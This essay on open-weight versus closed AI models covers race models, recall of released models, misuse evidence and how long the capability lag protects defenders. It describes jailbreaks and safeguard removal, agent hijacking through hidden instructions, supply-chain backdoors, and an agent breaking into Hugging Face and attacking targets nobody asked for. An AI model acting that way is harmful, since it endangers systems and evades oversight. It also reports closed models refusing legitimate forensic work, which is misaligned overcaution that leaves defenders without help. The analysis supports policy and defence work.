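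Gan lists three reasons why real releases fall short of this: they come late, labs keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. Even a short delay matters, because with Gan's numbers a four-month head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by 35 percent. The leading closed companies don't publish even the weights of their best models, so the competition among them, which drives the race in Gan's model, continues much as before.

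The market evidence doesn't show firms losing interest in the race. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that after R1 appeared in January 2025, people used both open and closed models more, and demand for compute did not fall. Kimi K3 was not clearly cheaper than competing frontier models after accounting for its speed and token use, though other open models are much cheaper for some valuable tasks and have won customers from closed ones. Closed companies might have invested even more without R1, but a sharp drop in the value of winning should have been visible in this evidence.

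Open competition seems to make each closed model lose value faster. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over the period it covers. In its model of demand, this raises the share of customers who choose the alternative to closed models from 19 to 39 percent. A closed model that is not updated would then lose about 66 percent of its sales in a year to improvements in that alternative, up from 41 percent.

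A closed company thus earns less from any one model, as the prize-shrinking argument predicts. But it also loses its income sooner if it stops improving, which gives it a reason to hurry. On balance, the argument looks weak for today's kind of openness, in which only the followers publish their weights. It would be much stronger if the leaders published theirs too.

A leader that publishes its discoveries openly can also give away something it could have traded. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The closed American companies have published little of their best work, so they still have this option.

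### Rivals who watch each other

None of the other recent models includes open weights. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) varies only the number of rivals. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build AGI, an AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

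Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but it makes the outcome more dangerous when there are many.

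These results apply to the ten or so developers near the frontier, not to everyone who downloads a model. They also assume a fixed pool of money, chips and researchers, which is doubtful even for those ten, because Chinese open-weight developers mostly bring their own instead of taking them from American competitors.

Models differ on what happens when one firm slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow as well if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals slow only partly. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that slows while a follower keeps racing. One limit, which caps the leader's own risk, raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent under one of the paper's two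 rules for when the danger ends, though it would look helpful if one ignored the follower. An open-weight developer that refused to slow down could be such a follower.

Two firms might also restrain themselves without any agreement. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is constant from then on, keeping pace with safety together is more profitable than racing together when the yearly hazard exceeds

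(1 − g)(α − β)

Here α is how fast a firm's profits grow when it progresses at full speed, and β is how fast they shrink when its rival does. If profits would rise by 20 percent a year if both firms race, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the threshold is a hazard of 10 percent a year.

Each firm must also resist the temptation to take the lead alone. When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course on its own. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. In between, either can be, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

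Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its newest capabilities can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Open weights let competitors examine the models a developer has released, but not the ones it is still working on. They also reveal nothing about closed companies' unreleased models, which matter most to a pact among leaders.

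An earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which stopping is permanent, shows that a larger group can still cooperate under demanding conditions. Suppose every firm sees immediately when another stops and knows the others are rational. The last firm still developing would eventually prefer to stop as well. The firm before it foresees this and stops too, and the same reasoning works back through any number of firms, so the race ends at a definite point.

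In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of two firms, the firms may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly. They always race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop under any circumstances. The chance of facing such a rival grows with the number of rivals. If each of ten rivals independently has a 5 percent chance of being a firm that would never stop, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them is.

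In this model, all the danger comes from developing the technology and none from using it. The model therefore reasonably describes companies worried about losing control of their next system, but it doesn't cover someone who uses downloaded weights to attack a hospital.

### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on human participants. They paired people, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

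The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but risked a setback. This risk grew with the share of unsafe choices the player had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and people were about as reckless when the maximum was 60 percent as when it was 90.

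A search for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants showed that they responded mostly to the race itself. An unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind were also more inclined to take risks than those who were ahead. These findings are more tentative than a confirmed prediction would be. If companies behave similarly, a strong release by a competitor, open or closed, could make them less careful even when they understand the danger.

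The experiment did not include open weights or vary the group size. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) did vary the group size, but its players were language models. In races of three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. These results are weak evidence about real developers, particularly because models that could recite the rules were sometimes wrong about who was ahead.

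## What can be watched and undone after release

Even actors who want to cooperate need to be able to notice that a model is causing harm and respond to it. A company that runs a closed model can do both, because every request goes through its servers, but a developer that has published its model's weights can do so only for people who use its own service.

### What the operator of a closed model can do

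Most of the measures an operator can take depend on seeing users' requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around its safeguards. This caused real problems with customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). When people run downloaded weights on their own machines, the developer receives no data from them. AISI counts this privacy among the benefits of open models. It is useful to a hospital with patient records, but it protects criminals equally well.

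An operator can also check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who misuse the model. Some attackers get around this by buying access from illegal resellers, but their requests still pass through the operator's servers, so the operator may catch them again. Nobody needs such an account to run downloaded weights. Hosting companies can ban customers too, but a user who has the weights can move to another host or buy hardware.

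Developers of closed models also put filters around them. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A developer can publish such a filter along with a model's weights, but users don't have to run it. Zhipu said that for GLM-5.3 it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August. Of these protections, only the effects of the training are included in the download, and users can remove built-in safeguards cheaply.

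Hugging Face hosts thousands of such altered models, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* When Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

If a closed model turns out to be harmful, its operator can replace it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

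The developer of an open model can still publish a better version, but whether users switch to it depends on whether the flaw hurts them or other people. In agent hijacking, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to trick a model into acting against its user. Honest users have good reason to install a version that resists this. But people who want a model to write exploits will keep the old version if the new one refuses.

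Closed developers also publish reports on the misuse they find, and Anthropic has promised to show the US government its reports before publication. But the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid its monitoring. When an attacker runs a model privately, the first people to notice are usually the victims or whoever investigates the break-in, after the harm has happened.

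### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

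Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

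One order to one company therefore changed what hundreds of millions of people could do, and the model came back to all of them with the fix in place. Downloaded weights can't be switched off this way. A government could order Moonshot or Zhipu to stop serving a model, but every existing copy would keep working.

It is less clear that this withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but outsiders can check the Kimi K2.7 result. If Anthropic is right, the ability was still available in Kimi K2.7 after the government's withdrawal, and nobody could recall that model's weights.

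The order would have mattered more if the technique had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which no open model could match in June. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 roughly matched the earlier Mythos Preview. Recalling a closed model achieves less as open models catch up with it.

The same problem affects a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which came out of the episode and which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first score is low if other widely available models can already do the same thing, so each strong open release could lower the severity scores of jailbreaks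 in closed models and make fixing them less urgent.

The withdrawal also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open models. They lost a service overnight because of a US government decision, and AISI notes that nobody can change or discontinue an open model that a user already has. If many foreign governments and companies switch, future recalls will reach fewer people.

### Why the gaps are hard to close

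Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. These problems arise partly because people can tamper with the models, their spread can't be reversed, no one monitors them centrally, and their supply chains are long.

Besides removing refusals, further training can give a model harmful abilities that the published version lacked, and even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken its safeguards. Testing only the published version therefore understates the risk. OpenAI accounted for this before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks and measuring the result. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

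Researchers are also trying to build models that resist tampering, for instance by filtering the training data. But Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble for most people. That would still help against amateurs, but much less against a state or a well-funded criminal group.

The supply chain is a problem even when nobody downstream means harm. A clinic's assistant might run on a model that one company trained, a second fine-tuned for medicine, a volunteer compressed, and a third company hosts, perhaps in four countries. Any of them could introduce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. If the assistant then harms a patient, investigators may struggle to establish who was responsible. Authorities who want to respond jointly first have to work out whom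 to contact, whereas in June the US government only had to contact Anthropic.

Casper and colleagues suggest work on provenance, meaning ways to trace where a model came from and how people use it, and releasing models in stages. Chinese developers already do something like staged release. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights two weeks later. Moonshot planned a gap of up to eleven days for Kimi K3. During the gap, the developer has all the controls it would have over a closed model and can still decide to withhold the weights.

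### Evidence of misuse

The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. Researchers have also found open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. The thousands of models on Hugging Face without safeguards are weaker evidence, because people may also want them for fiction or legitimate security work.

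The most important recent evidence on hacking is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post of November 24, 2026, in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI agents carry out an attack and that were designed for testing an organisation's own defences. The NCSC attributes the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to these frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers reportedly used the best-known framework, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

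This links open models to real attacks, but Martin doesn't say how many involved them and how many involved illegal resellers, which typically sell access to closed models. Martin also doesn't say which model the Commission's attackers used.

The timing is consistent with an effect of GLM-5.3, whose weights were released at the end of August. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that there was still no comparable rise in attacks. However, the frameworks may have spread at about the same time, and they would help an attacker using any capable model.

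The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC had called it almost certain that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. The reported attacks are consistent with that forecast, but they don't show how much of the rise would have happened with closed models alone.

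Other evidence is about AI in general. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own analyses indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. In one case Anthropic documented, a state-sponsored attacker turned the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, into an autonomous attack platform. Claude is a closed model, so the case shows that closed models' safeguards can fail too. Martin also reports that in the summer of 2026, models from four American developers, including Google and OpenAI, got into real systems during security tests. Those incidents are evidence about how well developers contain their models, but they don't involve criminals using open weights.

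No developer can report on models that people run privately, so the published cases probably understate the share of attacks that use open models, though nobody knows by how much.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

Releasing a model's weights puts it beyond its developer's control, but also lets other people test it without the developer's permission. In the summer of 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced Zhipu's published results on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then tested Zhipu's claims about the model and some things Zhipu had not reported.

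Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's programming ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a CAISI benchmark that tests how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. But CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding.

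Zhipu had published no results on safeguards for buyers or regulators to consult. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but it was probably harder to hijack than other open models.

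CAISI could do much less testing on Kimi K3 before its weights were released. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They acknowledge that their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

Independent testing is most valuable when the testers have different interests. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 would be easy to dismiss as an attack on a competitor if nobody else could examine the model. But CAISI had published an assessment twelve days earlier that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,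 researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an October 30 evaluation that the model was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

With several testers, the results also depend less on any one agency. In October the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISI, which it has renamed CAISSI, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the centre became less independent or stopped publishing, others could still test the next Chinese open model. But they could not fully replace its work on closed models, because CAISI tested those with their outer safeguards switched off and the public only gets versions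 with the safeguards on.

Open weights also let researchers record the numbers a model computes while answering, change some of them, and see how the answer changes, which nobody can do just by sending the model questions. The release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders, including the interpretability company Goodfire, do safety research on a model close to the frontier, and AISI's Model Transparency team uses open weights for some of its work. Such methods may become more important, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so ordinary testing could miss dangerous abilities. Closed developers can study their own models this way, but outsiders usually can't repeat the work.

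### What inspection misses

CAISI can examine GLM-5.3's weights to learn what the model can do, but not who has a copy or what they do with it, because the file is the same on a hospital's server as on a criminal's. Inspection may still be useful in diplomacy because it can help verify an agreement about what published models can do, such as a limit on hacking ability. But it can't verify a commitment about how people use them, such as a government's promise not to attack another country's power grid with AI.

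An evaluation also covers only the version that the evaluators ran. CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, and it treats its results on misuse as a lower bound. It warns that Zhipu's own service might perform differently, especially on safeguards. To find out how safe a particular product is, a regulator has to test that product, including any filters around the model.

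Finally, outside testers usually get the weights when everyone else does. If they find something alarming, they can warn people and help defenders prepare, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The results of the British and American test of Kimi K3 came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The testers found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to build exploits. Moonshot then published the weights.

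## How much time the lag buys

Dangerous abilities have so far tended to appear in closed models first, so anyone who watches those models gets some warning before an open one catches up. For building exploits, the warning lasted nearly five months, from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. During that time, selected defenders could use Mythos Preview while attackers had no similar model to download. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reportedly used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws, about ten times as many as with the older Claude Opus 4.6 (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle's Gambit*).

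Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET, called such a period an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Once one model has reached an ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so she expects most abilities to spread eventually. Preventing this permanently would take very intrusive controls. She would rather use the limited time after the first closed model reaches a dangerous ability to prepare for that ability to spread.

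How much an open release matters depends partly on when it comes. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible. GLM-5.3 had a high marginal risk for hacking in August because no earlier open model seems to have been able to build complete exploits. A second model with the same skills, released in November, would have added much less risk. But if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless compared with the one before it, even if the series as a whole has made attacks far easier.

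### Who a withheld model slows down

Keeping a model closed delays some groups more than others. A state agency might steal the weights, distil the model through its public service or find a comparable foreign one, while a small hospital's IT team may have none of these options. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference with three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders spread across many organisations.

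Suppose a developer withholds a model, and adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute. At a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the developer had published the weights, everyone would have had the model from the start. Publication therefore raises a group's expected ability at time *t* by

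q e^(−λt)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group.

Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, purely as an illustration. After a year without publication, the adversaries would have a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute, and the defenders a 50 percent chance. Publication then adds 39 percent of the model's full usefulness for the adversaries and 50 percent for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so they gain nearly all of the model's usefulness. Sophisticated adversaries gain more than defenders under other values. If λ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, who might buy access to a similar service, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' ability as to the defenders'.

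Buying access doesn't always work. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later said the attack came mainly from one of its internal research models, which it had been running in hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial closed models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so it did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This is only one case, and Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted self-hosted model as a fallback.

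Commey compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with few safeguards. With his illustrative values, the head start does slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, the head start in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent, and publication with few safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he let the assumptions vary more widely, keeping the model closed was best in 32.3 percent of combinations.

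His formula for the head start is more useful here. It gives the chance that defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the head start ends:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is now only the adversaries' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The fraction on the left is the defenders' chance of finishing first if the head start never ended. The rest of the formula lowers that chance to account for the head start's limited length.

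A long lag helps defenders little if they are slow to use it. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, defenders with a one-year head start succeed only 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited head start wouldn't noticeably improve their odds. If defenders need 4.8 months and adversaries need just over a year, as in Commey's illustrative values, defenders with the same one-year head start succeed 70 percent of the time.

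### When a head start protects

Landolt and colleagues model the race between attackers and defenders in more detail. Defenders have to find a flaw in a program, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install it gradually over nine weeks. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit, though they can also work backwards from a patch once it has shipped. Each side attempts one step a week, and better AI raises the chance that a step succeeds.

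If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues estimate 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. An attacker with the model therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. Repeating the calculation with their estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, and adding a week for shipping the patch, gives these averages for a single flaw:

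| Who has which model | Patch ships after | Exploit is ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If both sides have the better model, the patch arrives three weeks sooner and the exploit more than four weeks sooner, so defenders fall further behind. Defenders get ahead only if attackers are limited to the older model.

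The full model, which covers two flaws over 48 weeks and includes the attackers' second route, supports the same conclusion. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' losses hardly changed. Withholding Mythos Preview from attackers for 24 weeks, the best delay, brought the frequency back down to 0.27. With only one flaw, the best delay was about 12 weeks.

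These durations are rough. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. The best length also depends on how much the developer loses by waiting, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume. The case for some head start is stronger. When they varied the success rates within the panel's uncertainty, a head start beat both immediate release and permanent withholding in 80 to 95 percent of trials, depending on the pair of models.

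Landolt and colleagues' model has only one developer, which decides when attackers get the new AI system, but an open-weight competitor can end the head start for everyone. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 20 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a little short of the 24 weeks in the model. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability, or roughly 17 to 30 weeks. The current lag would therefore give defenders about the head start that Landolt and colleagues recommend, provided that defenders get access on the first day and safeguards keep attackers from using the closed model.

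Who gets early access matters too. Landolt and colleagues treat the defenders as a single player, so a patch from anyone with early access eventually reaches all users. Commey gives selected defenders slightly less than half the reach of an open release, since they won't know every organisation's software. His assumption seems more realistic for a hospital that runs custom software. Treating defenders as a single player is a reasonable simplification for Firefox, where one organisation writes the patch for all users.

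### When attackers can read the fix first

The lag between models lasts months, but defenders also depend on the much shorter time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before the update that contains it is released, and anyone who reads the fix learns something about the flaw.

In the October 2026 study by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into exploits for about $1,000 per release, which shows how useful this is to an attacker with an open model. The exploits were "one-click", meaning a victim only has to open a malicious page.

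For such flaws, the lag no longer gives defenders any extra time, because the open model is already available when the fix appears. Landolt and colleagues based their nine weeks on the software sector's average time to fix a known flaw, which is 63 days. Waiting for users to install updates at the usual pace is dangerous when an attacker has the exploit before the update ships, because the attacker can use it against each machine until its owner installs the update. *The Oracle's Gambit* probably understates this danger, since attackers in its model can't work backwards from a fix until after it has shipped.

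Even given the study's findings, early access to closed models can still help protect users. If Mozilla removed a flaw in May and users had the update by July, GLM-5.3 can't exploit it on their machines in September. But there will always be flaws that nobody finds in time. To protect users from those, software makers have to use the months of warning to change how they deliver fixes, for example by keeping the details of a flaw private until the update is ready and installing the update automatically within days. These changes also help against the next model.

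Some of the necessary coordination is under way. On July 14, 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by government and industry that collects flaws found with AI, checks them, and passes the most urgent ones to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that it has started receiving and ranking reports, but the announcement has no figures on how quickly the flaws are fixed. A clearinghouse that handles reports within days could save far more time than a slightly longer lag between models.

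### How long the leaders can slow down

The lag also limits how much time leading companies can gain by slowing down. Suppose they are *L* months ahead of the open-weight developers and cut their pace to a fraction *s* of normal, while the open developers continue at the normal pace. The lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months every month, so it is gone after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. By then the leaders have delayed their own progress by a total of *L* months, however much they slowed down.

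For example, leaders with a six-month lead lose it after six months if they stop completely. If they go at half speed, they lose it after twelve months, having made six months of progress. In both cases the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period but doesn't increase it.

The delay is longer if the followers slow down too. If their pace falls to a fraction *f* of normal, with *f* still above *s*, the total delay becomes

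L(1 − s)/(f − s)

If the leaders stop and the followers drop to half speed, the followers take 2*L* to catch up, or eight to twenty months for a lag *L* of four to ten months. Followers that depend heavily on distillation might slow that much without any agreement, though Lambert's account of how they train suggests a smaller slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research. The lag alone can't provide that much time. He argued for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that similar but more capable agents might take over much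 of the internet's computing equipment within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about closed models and the lag stays at four to ten months, open models would have that ability between about July 2027 and July 2028.

Amodei doesn't want companies to halt training. He wants them to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three parts:

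- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

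He expects coordinated pacing to give developers time without sacrificing the American lead in AI. That holds only if Chinese developers also slow down, because of an agreement or some other constraint. If they don't, each month of delay by the democratic companies shortens the lead by a month. The second part of the plan can therefore give developers at most as much time as the lag before it depends on the third part.

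Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who also head closed developers, soon supported the proposal (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. An open-weight developer could object even more strongly, since a limit that the leaders choose might also preserve their lead. This makes it harder to persuade Moonshot or Zhipu to join a pact drawn up by closed companies, even if the safety argument is right.

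In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. An American law of this kind could bind Amazon and Reflection as well as Anthropic, but Moonshot could keep training in China.

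### What the White House accord covers

Between the two essays, American companies made a joint commitment. On September 29, 2026, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

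The accord sets out four layers of control for each company: monitoring its models' abilities and alignment, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, hiring an independent auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The accord leaves open whether the four layers will later become law. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

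Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, have open-weight models among their main products, so the accord reaches some open developers. But Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign, and neither did Amazon or Reflection. None of the terms Basu and Gan describe concerns the publication of weights. An audit at Meta might find a problem before a release, when the company can still act on it, but the accord doesn't lengthen the lag or slow the developers who determine it.

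In Gan's model of competing labs, auditing safety work doesn't slow the signatories either. If audits led each of three labs to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the labs would also race harder, though the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent. If a common rule limited their speed as well, it would fall to 4 percent. The exact numbers depend on Gan's pessimistic starting scenario, but auditing a company's safety work wouldn't remove its reason to hurry.

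Audits could use up some of the warning time. If a closed developer spends three months on extra checks before anyone outside can use its model, and open developers keep working, defenders get three fewer months with the model before an open one matches it. The developer can avoid this by giving selected defenders access during the checks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Enough for software that people maintain

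Commey's formula can also show whether a lag of four to ten months gives defenders enough time. Suppose defenders start preparing on the day a closed model appears, and attackers have to wait for an open one. The chance that a defender finishes in time is then 1 − e^(−*L*/*m*), where *L* is the lag and *m* is the defender's average preparation time.

| Average preparation time | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
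|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| 4.8 months | 57% | 77% | 88% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | 34% |

These figures are optimistic, because some attackers will steal a model or get around a closed one's safeguards before an open model arrives.

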